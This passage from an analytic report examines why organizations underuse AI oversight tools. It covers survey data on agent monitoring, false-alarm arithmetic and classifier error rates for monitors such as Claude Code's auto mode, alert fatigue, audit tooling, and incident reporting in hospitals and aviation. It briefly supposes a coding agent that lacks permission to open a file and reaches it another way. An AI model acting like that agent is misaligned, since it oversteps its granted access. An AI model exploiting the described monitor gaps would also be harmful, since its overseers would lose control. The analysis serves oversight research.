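| It has mature governance of agents | about 20% | Deloitte |
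| It has monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% | EconoTimes |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of use. An organization can write a policy in a week without acquiring any tool, while "mature" governance requires several working tools and a judgment about quality. Question wording also affects the attitudes people report. In the March poll, 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive AI vetting". But in a survey of 3,600 business managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 45% named strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26% named deploying AI as fast as possible (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Few managers would choose exhaustive vetting of anything or say they don't care about responsible use.

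The results depend just as much on who answers. Senior leaders were twice as likely to say they could halt an agent immediately as ISACA's specialists were to say they could halt an AI system within an hour. The specialists may know more about what happens, or they may work in departments that don't operate the AI. Because 56% of the specialists did not know, the true share of their organizations that can halt a system within an hour could be anywhere from 32% to 88%, even if everyone who gave an answer was right. Counting "don't know" as "no" would give 32%, while leaving those people out would give a much higher figure, because most of those who gave a time said less than an hour.

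Other surveys show the same split between ranks and departments. Accounting Today's *Lack of governance coordination on AI costing companies* cites a poll by WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use digital tools. In that poll, 88% of executives said their AI tools were adequate, compared with 21% of frontline workers. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, found that 39% of chief information and technology officers thought their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, but only 7% of chief operating officers agreed. If senior people disagree this much about things they can see, a single executive's answer about which monitors are running deserves little weight. Pogorelec makes a similar point about the Vanson Bourne survey, in which managers could report only what they believed was running.

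These surveys also concentrate on large companies. Vanson Bourne's respondents all worked at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of those at companies with revenue of up to $5 billion, 90% said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. Small organizations may well have even wider gaps, but they are not included in these samples.

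The hardest part of measuring how often oversight tools go unused is counting the systems they ought to cover. In a survey reported by TechInformed, 47% of respondents had no automated central inventory of the AI agents in their organization. A company without one might know of 40 agents, monitor 30 of them, and report 75% coverage. If staff have set up another 60 agents that nobody listed, the true figure is 30%.

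Unlisted AI agents seem to be common. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems, The Paypers reports. This is compatible with the 26% of companies that said they could not detect unauthorized agents, because a company usually learns that it had unknown agents by finding some. A good detection tool can therefore make a company's record look worse, while companies that have never looked can honestly report that they know of no problem.

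Even a complete inventory of AI systems would not show which tools each one needs. An agent that can sign contracts probably needs a monitor, but a program that suggests meeting times may not. If every system counts equally, an organization could reach 90% coverage while leaving its most dangerous agent unmonitored. Weighting systems by the harm they could do would give a better measure, but people would disagree about the weights.

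Commercial interest can bias the results in either direction. A firm that sells assurance has reason to ask questions that reveal gaps and to put the largest gap in its headline, while the executives who answer have reason to make their companies look well run. These biases may not cancel out.

### Evidence that does not depend on managers' answers

Published documents are one way to check whether AI developers use oversight tools. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models, and the AI Agent Index catalogs what developers publish about their agents, including their safety testing. Both measure disclosure, which can understate or overstate use. A company may monitor every agent and publish nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Another may publish test results for one version of a model and never repeat the test. Published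 results, if genuine, show that a company ran a test at least once, but they give little indication of how many of its systems or versions it tested.

US federal agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, which could help outsiders estimate what share of those systems have been audited. Incomplete lists would probably make that share look higher than it is, because an agency is unlikely to have audited a system it forgot to list.

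The most direct evidence is in an organization's technical logs. If the logs record every agent session and show which ones a monitor checked, the organization can calculate its coverage, the share of sessions that were monitored. A large number of monitored sessions, such as OpenAI's, does not establish coverage without the total number of sessions. Outsiders can seldom see these logs, and a company that keeps no record of unmonitored sessions could not calculate its own coverage.

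### What is known about each kind of tool

The available figures suggest that about half of large organizations monitor most of their AI agents in some way, and that fewer can respond quickly. The main evidence is the 52% who reported real-time oversight. TechInformed's figures also support this, since 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Only 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's unauthorized action within minutes, while 55% said they could detect it within hours but would have to contain it by hand. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 11% automatically blocked agents that went beyond their permitted scope. Another 24% required only that the action be logged, which may be too late if the agent has just sent a payment.

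There is no good estimate of the share of AI activity that monitors cover across organizations. These surveys also don't show how coverage differs within a company, for example between a customer service agent and an experimental system in a research department. That difference was central to OpenAI's incident in July 2026.

Organizations give conflicting answers about whether they are ready for an AI audit. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that only 27% actually were. When Grant Thornton asked business leaders whether they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, 78% were not confident that they could, according to Accounting Today. The mention of an outside auditor and a deadline may have made them more cautious. Among organizations that had fully implemented AI, however, 75% were very confident. They may have learned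 from experience, or good controls may have made it easier for them to expand their use of AI.

Readiness for an audit is a poor measure of how many audits take place. An organization can be ready and never commission one, or commission one to find out what it lacks. The missing figure is the share of AI systems that someone has checked against stated criteria within, say, the past year.

Neely reports that 92% of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The 92% is a share of companies, not of reviews, and companies may choose to review the deployments that worry them most. But if reviews of worrying systems regularly change what companies do, the 47% of companies that have bypassed governance to save time have probably deployed some systems that a review would have changed or stopped.

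Incident reporting has the weakest figures, although organizations clearly have incidents to report. In the December survey, EY found that 99% of organizations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair. The survey did not assess how serious these were. In the September survey of large US companies, only 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects. An organization that records only incidents with such effects will leave out most of its near misses, which often reveal a fault with the least harm.

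The best available figures are for incident response plans. *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*, published by The Global Legal Post, reports on a Grant Thornton survey of 950 business leaders. About 20% had a tested plan, 48% had a written plan that they had never tested, 29% were still developing one, and 3% had none. If a written plan counts as acquisition and a test counts as first use, 68% had acquired a plan and 20% had used one, an assimilation gap of 48 percentage points. The price of software can't explain this gap, since anyone can test a plan by gathering the people named in it and walking through an imagined failure.

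The share of incidents that staff report is harder to establish, because unreported incidents leave no record to count. The number of reports can also be misleading. A company with 40 reports a year may have more failures than one with four, or its staff may just be more willing to report them.

An organization with two separate ways of finding incidents can estimate roughly how many both miss. Suppose staff report 20 incidents, a monitor finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. Staff then reported 10 of the monitor's 50, or 20%. If they report the same share of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of about 100, of which 40 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if the same obvious incidents tend to end up on both lists. OpenAI found complete overlap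 between employees' reports and its monitor's flags. This may mean that the monitor missed very little, or that employees and the monitor both caught the same conspicuous behavior.

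## Are the tools too hard to use, or not good enough?

Programmers at Facebook ignored almost everything a bug-finding program reported when its results arrived as a list, but fixed most of what it reported when the results appeared during code review. This is the strongest evidence that how a tool fits into people's work can decide whether they use it. AI oversight tools have similar problems of fit. A more basic problem with some of them is that nobody has established whether they work.

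### The same tool at a different moment

Infer is a static analysis program, meaning it looks for faults in code without running it. Facebook's Infer team at first ran it every night on all the code of the company's Android app. They went through the list of issues by hand and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms, but the developers fixed almost none of the issues.

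The team then had Infer check each proposed code change and post its findings as comments in code review, where programmers discuss a change before adding it to the product. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose to more than 70%, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed.

The developers explained this partly by the effort of switching between tasks. A programmer who gets a report about old code has to drop the current problem and remember how the old code worked, while a programmer in code review is already thinking about the code. The nightly list also often reached the wrong person, since whoever caused a fault might have left the company, whereas a comment on a new change usually reaches the person who wrote it. Speed also mattered, because Infer took about 15 minutes per change on average, and if it had taken an hour, its comments could have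 come too late for the discussion.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the first trial involved very few issues. The bugs also differed, because the comments in code review covered newly introduced faults, while the nightly list covered faults in code that was already running. Some of those may never have caused any trouble, so developers could sensibly have put them last. But a rise from near zero to 70% is probably too large for that difference alone to explain.

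Facebook went further with a second tool, Zoncolan, which looks for security flaws. Zoncolan comments directly on a programmer's change when it finds the types of flaw it identifies most reliably. Less certain findings go to the security engineer on duty, and the rest go to a list that security specialists search when they review a project. Staff acted on about 80% of its reports. In six months they fixed 211 severe flaws during code review and 122 more that Zoncolan had found in existing code. An organization could route an AI monitor's alerts in the same way, so that doubtful cases go only to people with the time and knowledge to judge them.

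Most companies don't have a team that adapts a tool to its users in this way. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) describes interviews with 20 developers, all of whom thought such tools were worth using. Nineteen had trouble understanding the results, 17 complained that the tools were hard to customize, 15 complained about how they fitted into their work, and 14 complained about the output, which was often a long list of warnings with many false alarms. One developer said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." Another was reluctant to switch off an annoying warning because he might forget to switch it on again.

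Everyone in the study had already used static analysis tools, so the interviews can't show why some people never start. Sixteen of the 20 participants also worked at a single large company. But the study shows that believing in a tool's benefits is not enough to keep people using it, and the complaints suggest that poor usability discourages use mainly after an organization has acquired the tool.

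### AI tools that don't fit the work

In more than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported that tools, guidelines and policies for responsible AI were too abstract or too general for practitioners' work. This count doesn't measure what share of practitioners have the problem, but it suggests that the problem is common. The problem appears in studies from 2025 as well as in the earliest ones.

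Making these tools easier to use would not solve some of their problems. Many address the wrong stage of the work. Fairness toolkits mostly check a finished model's predictions, which is little help to a team that is still labeling data or choosing what the model should predict. Others address the wrong kind of system. A toolkit written for models that approve or reject loan applications has no measure for a chatbot that manipulates a customer's emotions. Industry rules can also get in the way, since fairness checks often need each person's race or sex, and banks face limits on collecting such data.

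Practitioners also misuse tools they don't understand. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which people who wanted to use fairness toolkits could not tell the main measures apart. A team with this problem could report that the same system passes or fails, depending on which measure it used. The invented hiring system from earlier, which passed 50% of men and 30% of women on to an interview, failed on disparate impact, which compares the shares of all applicants who pass. Another common measure, equal opportunity, compares only qualified applicants. If the people the system passed were exactly the qualified ones, it would do perfectly on that measure.

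In one study in the review, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each meant, then chose some to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex. But a model can often infer sex from other data, such as a career break, and without the column it is harder to check whether women get worse results. Data scientists in a 2020 study trusted charts they didn't fully understand and explained away suspicious behavior by the model. A survey would have counted all of these people as users of oversight tools.

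Tool design shows signs of improving. Nineteen of the 161 papers proposed a tool or process for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and researchers created many of these with practitioners. One, Farsight, points out possible harms while a team is still building a prototype on a large language model. But academics often test such tools without the deadlines and existing software of a real company.

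### What auditors can and can't find

There are many audit tools, but the supply looks smaller when they are sorted by what they do. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organizations. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit in which an auditor would use them. The counts for each stage add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

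| Stage of the audit | What a tool helps the auditor do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Decide what to check the system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what the model does | 116 |
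| Audit communication | Present the results to others | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for changes after the audit | 13 |

The total overstates how many tools an auditor can use. Only 8% of the 184 tools for standards included any code or data, and 75 were statements of principle and similar documents. A company that wants to audit its hiring system will find plenty of documents on what fairness means and many programs for calculating it, but almost nothing to help it decide what to do about the result.

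Ojewale and colleagues also found no tool for cleaning and organizing an audit's data, which is some of the most laborious work. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work went into understanding what the tables and columns meant and finding useful measures in them. A journalist described writing custom programs to collect data from websites and then working constantly to keep them running. Many of the practitioners adapted existing tools or built their own.

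Better tools would not remove every obstacle these auditors described. Outside auditors often could not get the data they needed because the company under audit controlled it, and some feared legal action if they collected it themselves. A company auditing its own systems has neither problem, so its internal auditors may face different obstacles.

The interviewees came mainly from the researchers' networks in North America and Europe. The catalogue ends in September 2023, before most of today's tools for monitoring AI agents existed, so the shortage of tools for the later stages of an audit may have eased since.

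### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a monitor with a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Say an organization's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the day's alerts take about 85 hours, which is full-time work for about eleven people.

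In general, if there are N actions and h of them are harmful, and the monitor catches a share c of the harmful ones and flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of alerts that are real is

hc / (hc + (N − h)f).

When h is tiny compared with N, this share depends much more on the false alarm rate f than on the catch rate c. The table compares the first monitor with three alternatives.

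| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 85 hours |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 85 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% | 10 hours |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 12 | 100 | 11% | 9 hours |

Making the monitor catch every harmful action hardly changes the reviewers' workload. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% reduces the number of reviewers needed from eleven to little more than one, and about one alert in seven then points to a harmful action.

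When reviewers are scarce, a less sensitive monitor can even help them find more harmful actions. Suppose the organization has ten hours a day to review alerts, enough for 120. Staff who pick alerts at random from the first monitor in the table will find about two of the 20 harmful actions, while staff using the last monitor can check every alert and will find 12. Ranking the alerts by severity would narrow the difference only if the ranking is good.

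Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published error rates for an automatic check of this kind. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether each action is safe enough to go ahead. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from inside the company and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

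At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the million actions in the example would produce about 4,000 false alerts a day, which would take more than 330 hours to check. Auto mode avoids most of that work because the classifier decides instead of passing every doubtful case to a person. An organization that wants a person to judge each alert needs a much lower false alarm rate or far fewer actions to watch.

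### Alert fatigue

The calculation assumes that people check each alert with the same care, but they may become less careful after hundreds of false ones. Hospitals have dealt with this for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously, and doctors can override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers a hospital where 92,272 orders set off 7,098 such alerts, and doctors overrode 92% of them. Early studies at other hospitals found override rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and the most recent ones found 91% to 96%, so twenty years of new software have not solved the problem.

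A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center whose staff received an average of 48 alerts for each patient admitted. A later review found that 92% of the alerts were clinically insignificant, so doctors who overrode 92% of them could have been right every time. But if overriding becomes automatic, doctors may also dismiss the roughly four alerts per patient that matter.

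Some evidence suggests that the sheer number of alerts wears down attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and felt less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. The data came partly from the nurses' own reports and covered a single point in time. Wards with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and busier nurses.

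Heavy overriding is not inevitable. The medical center with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it to be more selective. This cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the new system more readily. If the redesign kept the four alerts that mattered, they would have made up about a third of the new total. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a study of 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, doctors accepted 71% to 78% of alerts, depending on the department. Many of those alerts concerned doses above the maximum, which may be easier to judge and correct than a possible interaction between two drugs.

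AI users show the same fatigue. Unless auto mode is on, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Like the hospital override rates, that figure alone doesn't establish fatigue, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic also measured how often people stopped dangerous commands, which is a much better test. Hyrax, a website for software developers, reports that the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the decline over a session is what we would expect from the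 hospital research.

Poor usability can lead directly to non-use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who tire of approving requests can switch off all the approval prompts with a single setting, which the company considers unsafe in most situations. The prompts were already installed and on by default, and some users turned them off because of the repeated interruptions.

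Alerts from a monitor that works in the background may be even easier to neglect. A doctor has to dismiss a warning before going on with the prescription, and a Claude Code user has to answer before the agent continues, but staff can ignore alerts sent to a queue without doing anything. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes this problem with the company's general engineering alerts. Engineers had hundreds of tasks waiting, and less important warnings could hide a serious one. Each new monitoring system added to the total, so buying another monitor can make an organization's existing ones less useful.

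### When leaving a tool off is reasonable

A tool can be easy to use without being worth using. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most evaluated whether people could use the tool, usually in small studies away from real workplaces. Few evaluated whether using it changed how companies developed AI, let alone whether anyone was better off. A manager who declines to adopt one of these tools for lack of evidence that it works may be right that the evidence is lacking.

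Some professional AI auditors have similar doubts. Discussing monitoring and validation tools, a practitioner at a startup told Ojewale and colleagues, "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods." SHAP, which estimates how much each piece of input data contributed to a model's decision, was the most popular AI tool for performance analysis in their catalogue, measured by activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other researchers have argued that its results are easy to misuse and may be a poor basis for judging whether a decision was fair, but government guidance often recommends such methods.

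A weak tool can do harm if it replaces a better check. Imagine a company with 100 AI systems, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Its engineers review each system by hand and find 10 of the 20. The company then buys an automatic audit that finds only 6, and drops the manual review because the audit is faster and produces a certificate. It now releases 14 flawed systems instead of 10, and its managers feel safer than before. If the company had kept both checks, and the audit had caught the same 30% of the flawed systems the engineers missed, it would have released 7.

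False confidence can spread to people outside the company. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that without clear standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has been audited, and that such claims may make bias and harm worse. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey led by Costanza-Chock of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools such as IBM's AIF360 but only 7% followed a standardized framework for the whole audit. Two companies could each announce an audit after checking quite different things. Law can add to the problem when a cursory audit satisfies a rule.

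These arguments are strongest for audits and fairness measures whose results are hard to check. They are weaker for a monitor that flags a specific action, because a person can look at the action and see whether the monitor was right. Their strength also depends on what the tool would replace. If nobody is watching an AI agent, a monitor that catches half of its harmful actions is an improvement, unless people give the agent more freedom because of the monitor, as some companies in EY's December survey may have done.

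### Whether tools improve without use

A good argument against waiting is that many faults appear only when people use a tool on real work. The Infer team knew a great deal about static analysis and still did not foresee that developers would ignore their list. Zoncolan could not have been finished before people used it, because its developers relied on security engineers to report false alarms so they could correct the analysis. When the engineers found a new type of flaw, the developers tried to write a rule for it and tested the rule with them before switching it on everywhere.

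Hospitals have found faults in their alerts that would be hard to predict in a laboratory. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives several examples. One alert, which reminds doctors who are admitting a patient to check which medicines the patient takes at home, also fired when a doctor from an outpatient clinic opened the record. Another alert about medicines fired when doctors started their part of the process before the pharmacists had finished theirs. The software didn't match the way the staff worked, though the medical knowledge behind the alerts was sound. The staff's responses to the alerts were part of the evidence for these faults.

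Berman and colleagues support the same conclusion when they define effectiveness as how far one can show that a tool caused the desired outcome in a given context. A study in a university laboratory can't establish that for a bank, so at some point a bank has to try the tool, and there will be no evidence if every organization waits for the others to produce it.

The reply justifies trying a tool, but not relying on it. An organization can run a new monitor on part of its systems, keep its existing checks, and plant some harmful actions to see how many the monitor catches. If it finds after a month that only 1% of the alerts were real, it can justifiably adjust the monitor or drop it. Using a tool improves it only if someone records its errors and someone is able to correct them. Hospital staff, for example, overrode alerts for twenty years, and the average override rate did not fall much.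 An organization that bought a closed product may have no way to correct it.

An organization has a stronger case for not using a tool whose validity it doubts if it has investigated those doubts. A company that tested a monitor, found it useless and wrote down why has made a reasonable decision, but one that cites false alarms without measuring them can't yet know whether its reason is true.

### What poor usability can't explain

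Usability explains much of what happens after an organization acquires a tool, including the alerts nobody reads, the permission requests users switch off, and the toolkits that don't suit a chatbot. The evidence is better than for most claims about oversight tools because it includes a large change in behavior at Facebook after a change in presentation and a measured decline in attention at Anthropic.

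Difficulty explains much less about why organizations also neglect easy safety measures, such as testing a written plan for AI incidents. Inertia may matter more in such cases. Similarly, Germans who avoided online government services mentioned habit about twice as often as complexity.

Difficulty of use also doesn't easily explain why people would leave a tool they built themselves turned off, since they understand its results and can change whatever annoys them. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents produced only about seven moderate alerts a day, a light load for a company of its size. Connecting a monitor to different systems can still take real engineering work, but a company that has already built the monitor knows roughly how much and can decide whether to do it.

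Bad usability can also be a sign that an organization doesn't care much whether anyone uses the tool. When Facebook's developers ignored Infer, the company had a team whose job was to notice and try something else, and the team fixed the problem by showing the same results at another time. If a monitor has raised mostly false alarms for two years and nobody has adjusted it, the false alarms explain why the staff ignore it, but the managers' failure to fix it still needs an explanation.

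## Do people distrust the tools or fear what they reveal?

People can avoid an oversight tool because they doubt its results, or because they fear what will happen to them if the results are right. A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose may leave the hospital's reporting form blank because they are sure it works and fear the consequences.

Incident reporting is the best place to look for this kind of fear, because people have little reason to doubt the accuracy of a report form, and it does nothing until somebody decides to fill it in. In aviation, reports have fallen by half when people lost their protection. In hospitals, most unreported harm seems to go unreported because staff don't regard it as something to report, rather than because they are afraid.

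### Unreported harm in hospitals

American hospitals must track harm to patients to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012), a study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined 293 cases in which medical care had harmed a Medicare patient discharged in October 2008. All 189 hospitals in the study had a reporting system. According to the hospitals, staff had reported 40 of the cases, or about 14%, including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

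For each case that staff had not reported, hospital administrators gave the likely reason.

| What happened to the case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Staff reported it | 14% |
| Staff usually report such cases but did not report this one | 25% |
| Not seen as reportable: no perceptible error caused it | 12% |
| Not seen as reportable: an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| Not seen as reportable: it did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
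| Not seen as reportable: not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Not seen as reportable: it happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Not seen as reportable: other reasons, or none given | 11% |

The list does not include fear of punishment. This is only weak evidence that fear didn't keep staff silent, because administrators gave the reasons, not the nurses and doctors who had stayed silent. Administrators may not know that staff are afraid, or may not want to tell a federal inspector.

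The pattern of reporting does fit the administrators' account, though. Hospitals had trained staff to report falls, and staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related cases, such as infections. Fear alone would not produce that difference, because a fall can look like somebody's fault at least as easily as an infection can.

If the administrators sorted the cases correctly, fear can explain only the 25% that staff would normally have reported, because people who see nothing to report have no reason to fear reporting. Even some of those cases probably went unreported for other reasons, since the administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all of these cases, the reporting rate would have risen from 14% to 38%.

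The inspector general later did a similar study of patients discharged in October 2018, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Of the 266 cases for which hospitals gave details, they had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not classify the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The newer study counted every surveillance system, and hospitals found most of the captured cases by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, which depends little on anyone's willingness to admit mistakes. The higher capture rate therefore does not mean that staff became more than twice as willing to report.

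The reasons had changed little. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed cases to be harm. Hospitals said another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Some hospitals required a report only when a patient died or suffered serious injury.

Fear may matter more when a hospital has to tell outsiders. A companion memo from HHS OIG found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases to an outside authority, and they reported 5. The hospitals had already recorded the harm, so they could not have overlooked it. They may have left the other 10 unreported to avoid a regulator's attention, or because staff did not know the rules.

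AI developers are likely to have the same difficulty with definitions. If a coding agent lacks permission to open a file and finds another way to access it, one engineer may see a security incident while another sees a resourceful agent. Promising confidentiality would not get the second engineer to file a report, because that engineer doesn't think there is anything to report.

### How aviation made reporting safer for the reporter

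In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

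The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, started a safety reporting program in 1975. It promised to waive discipline in most cases, but pilots and controllers were uneasy about confessing to the agency that enforced the rules, according to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. After six months the program had received no reports, and the pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive them, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to discipline anyone, to collect the reports instead. Billings recorded that NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter.

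*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony to Congress that reporting rose about tenfold under NASA. That can't be right if the earlier program received no reports, but both accounts describe a large rise. The FAA offered a waiver both before and after the change, so having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA probably made much of the difference. But aviation organizations, which had mostly opposed the FAA's program, also began urging their members to take part, after persuading the FAA to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database.

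FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how a report travels through the system today:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends a report to NASA. A strip on the form carries the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA forwards it to the Justice Department, and if it describes an accident, to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA receives these reports too, with the names still on them.
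3. An analyst studies each remaining report and may contact the sender for more detail. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the sender as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.
5. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards. It places selected reports in a database that anyone can search.

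The FAA may not use such a report to punish anyone. But it may learn of the mistake another way, for example from a controller who saw on radar that an aircraft was too low. The FAA can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions are met: the violation was inadvertent; it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years; and the pilot can prove he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

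Reynard, who directed the system, regarded "use immunity" as the essential one of these two protections. It keeps the report itself out of any case against the reporter. He thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without "transactional immunity", which spares the reporter the penalty even when the evidence comes from elsewhere.

Waiving penalties can hinder enforcement. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots over two years, during which the FAA completed 324. He also said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The system's defenders answered that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. In the compromise that followed, the FAA kept the waiver but withheld it from people with an earlier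 violation and limited it to the person who filed the report. It had previously covered everyone involved in the incident.

People kept filing reports after the waiver was narrowed. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, and it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Air traffic has grown since then, so the comparison can't show how many reports the change deterred, but it shows that a reporting system can attract many reports without offering complete amnesty.

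### What 100,000 reports a year can't show

NASA's system receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to a federal notice that Wiles cites in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, but the total number of incidents is unknown. Two pilots may also report the same event, and some people file mainly to protect themselves. The FAA cautions that NASA does not verify most reports and that some groups have more reason to report than others. It advises against using the database to measure trends.

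A busy reporting system can still miss a lot, as the example of air traffic controllers shows. Before late 2009, controllers supplied about 1% of the reports NASA received. The FAA then introduced a separate non-punitive program for them under a labor agreement, with local committees to review the reports and copies sent to NASA. Controllers' share rose to about 10% (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*). They filed 8,474 reports through the new program in 2010. The most they had filed directly with NASA in any year since 2001 was 1,689, in 2006.

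The fivefold increase in reports presumably came from more complete reporting rather than more incidents. Controllers had been leaving thousands of events unreported each year, even though NASA's system already offered them confidentiality. The new program may have succeeded because of its protections, or because the union and local managers promoted it and controllers could see that a committee dealt with their reports.

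### What happens when protection disappears

Cases where people lose protection are more informative, because the reporting form and the work stay much the same. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007) by Christensen, who was a director at the authority.

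Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported that controllers' incident reports still fell by 50%. In the United States, the FAA ran a program from 1968 for reporting near misses between aircraft, but withdrew immunity after about a year. Eisenbraun describes a dramatic fall in reports, after which the FAA abandoned the program.

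These cases are the strongest evidence that fear changes whether people use an oversight tool, though none had a comparison group and the accounts come largely from people who wanted reporters to have legal protection. In Denmark, some of the fall in reports may have been a protest by airlines. But in each of the three countries, people who had been reporting stopped soon after the risk to them increased. By contrast, the European research on trust in government found only that people who trust government use online services more, which could be true for many other reasons.

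The effects of adding protection are harder to isolate. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Reports of flight incidents then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). The same law made it illegal not to report, so the increase can't be credited to trust alone.

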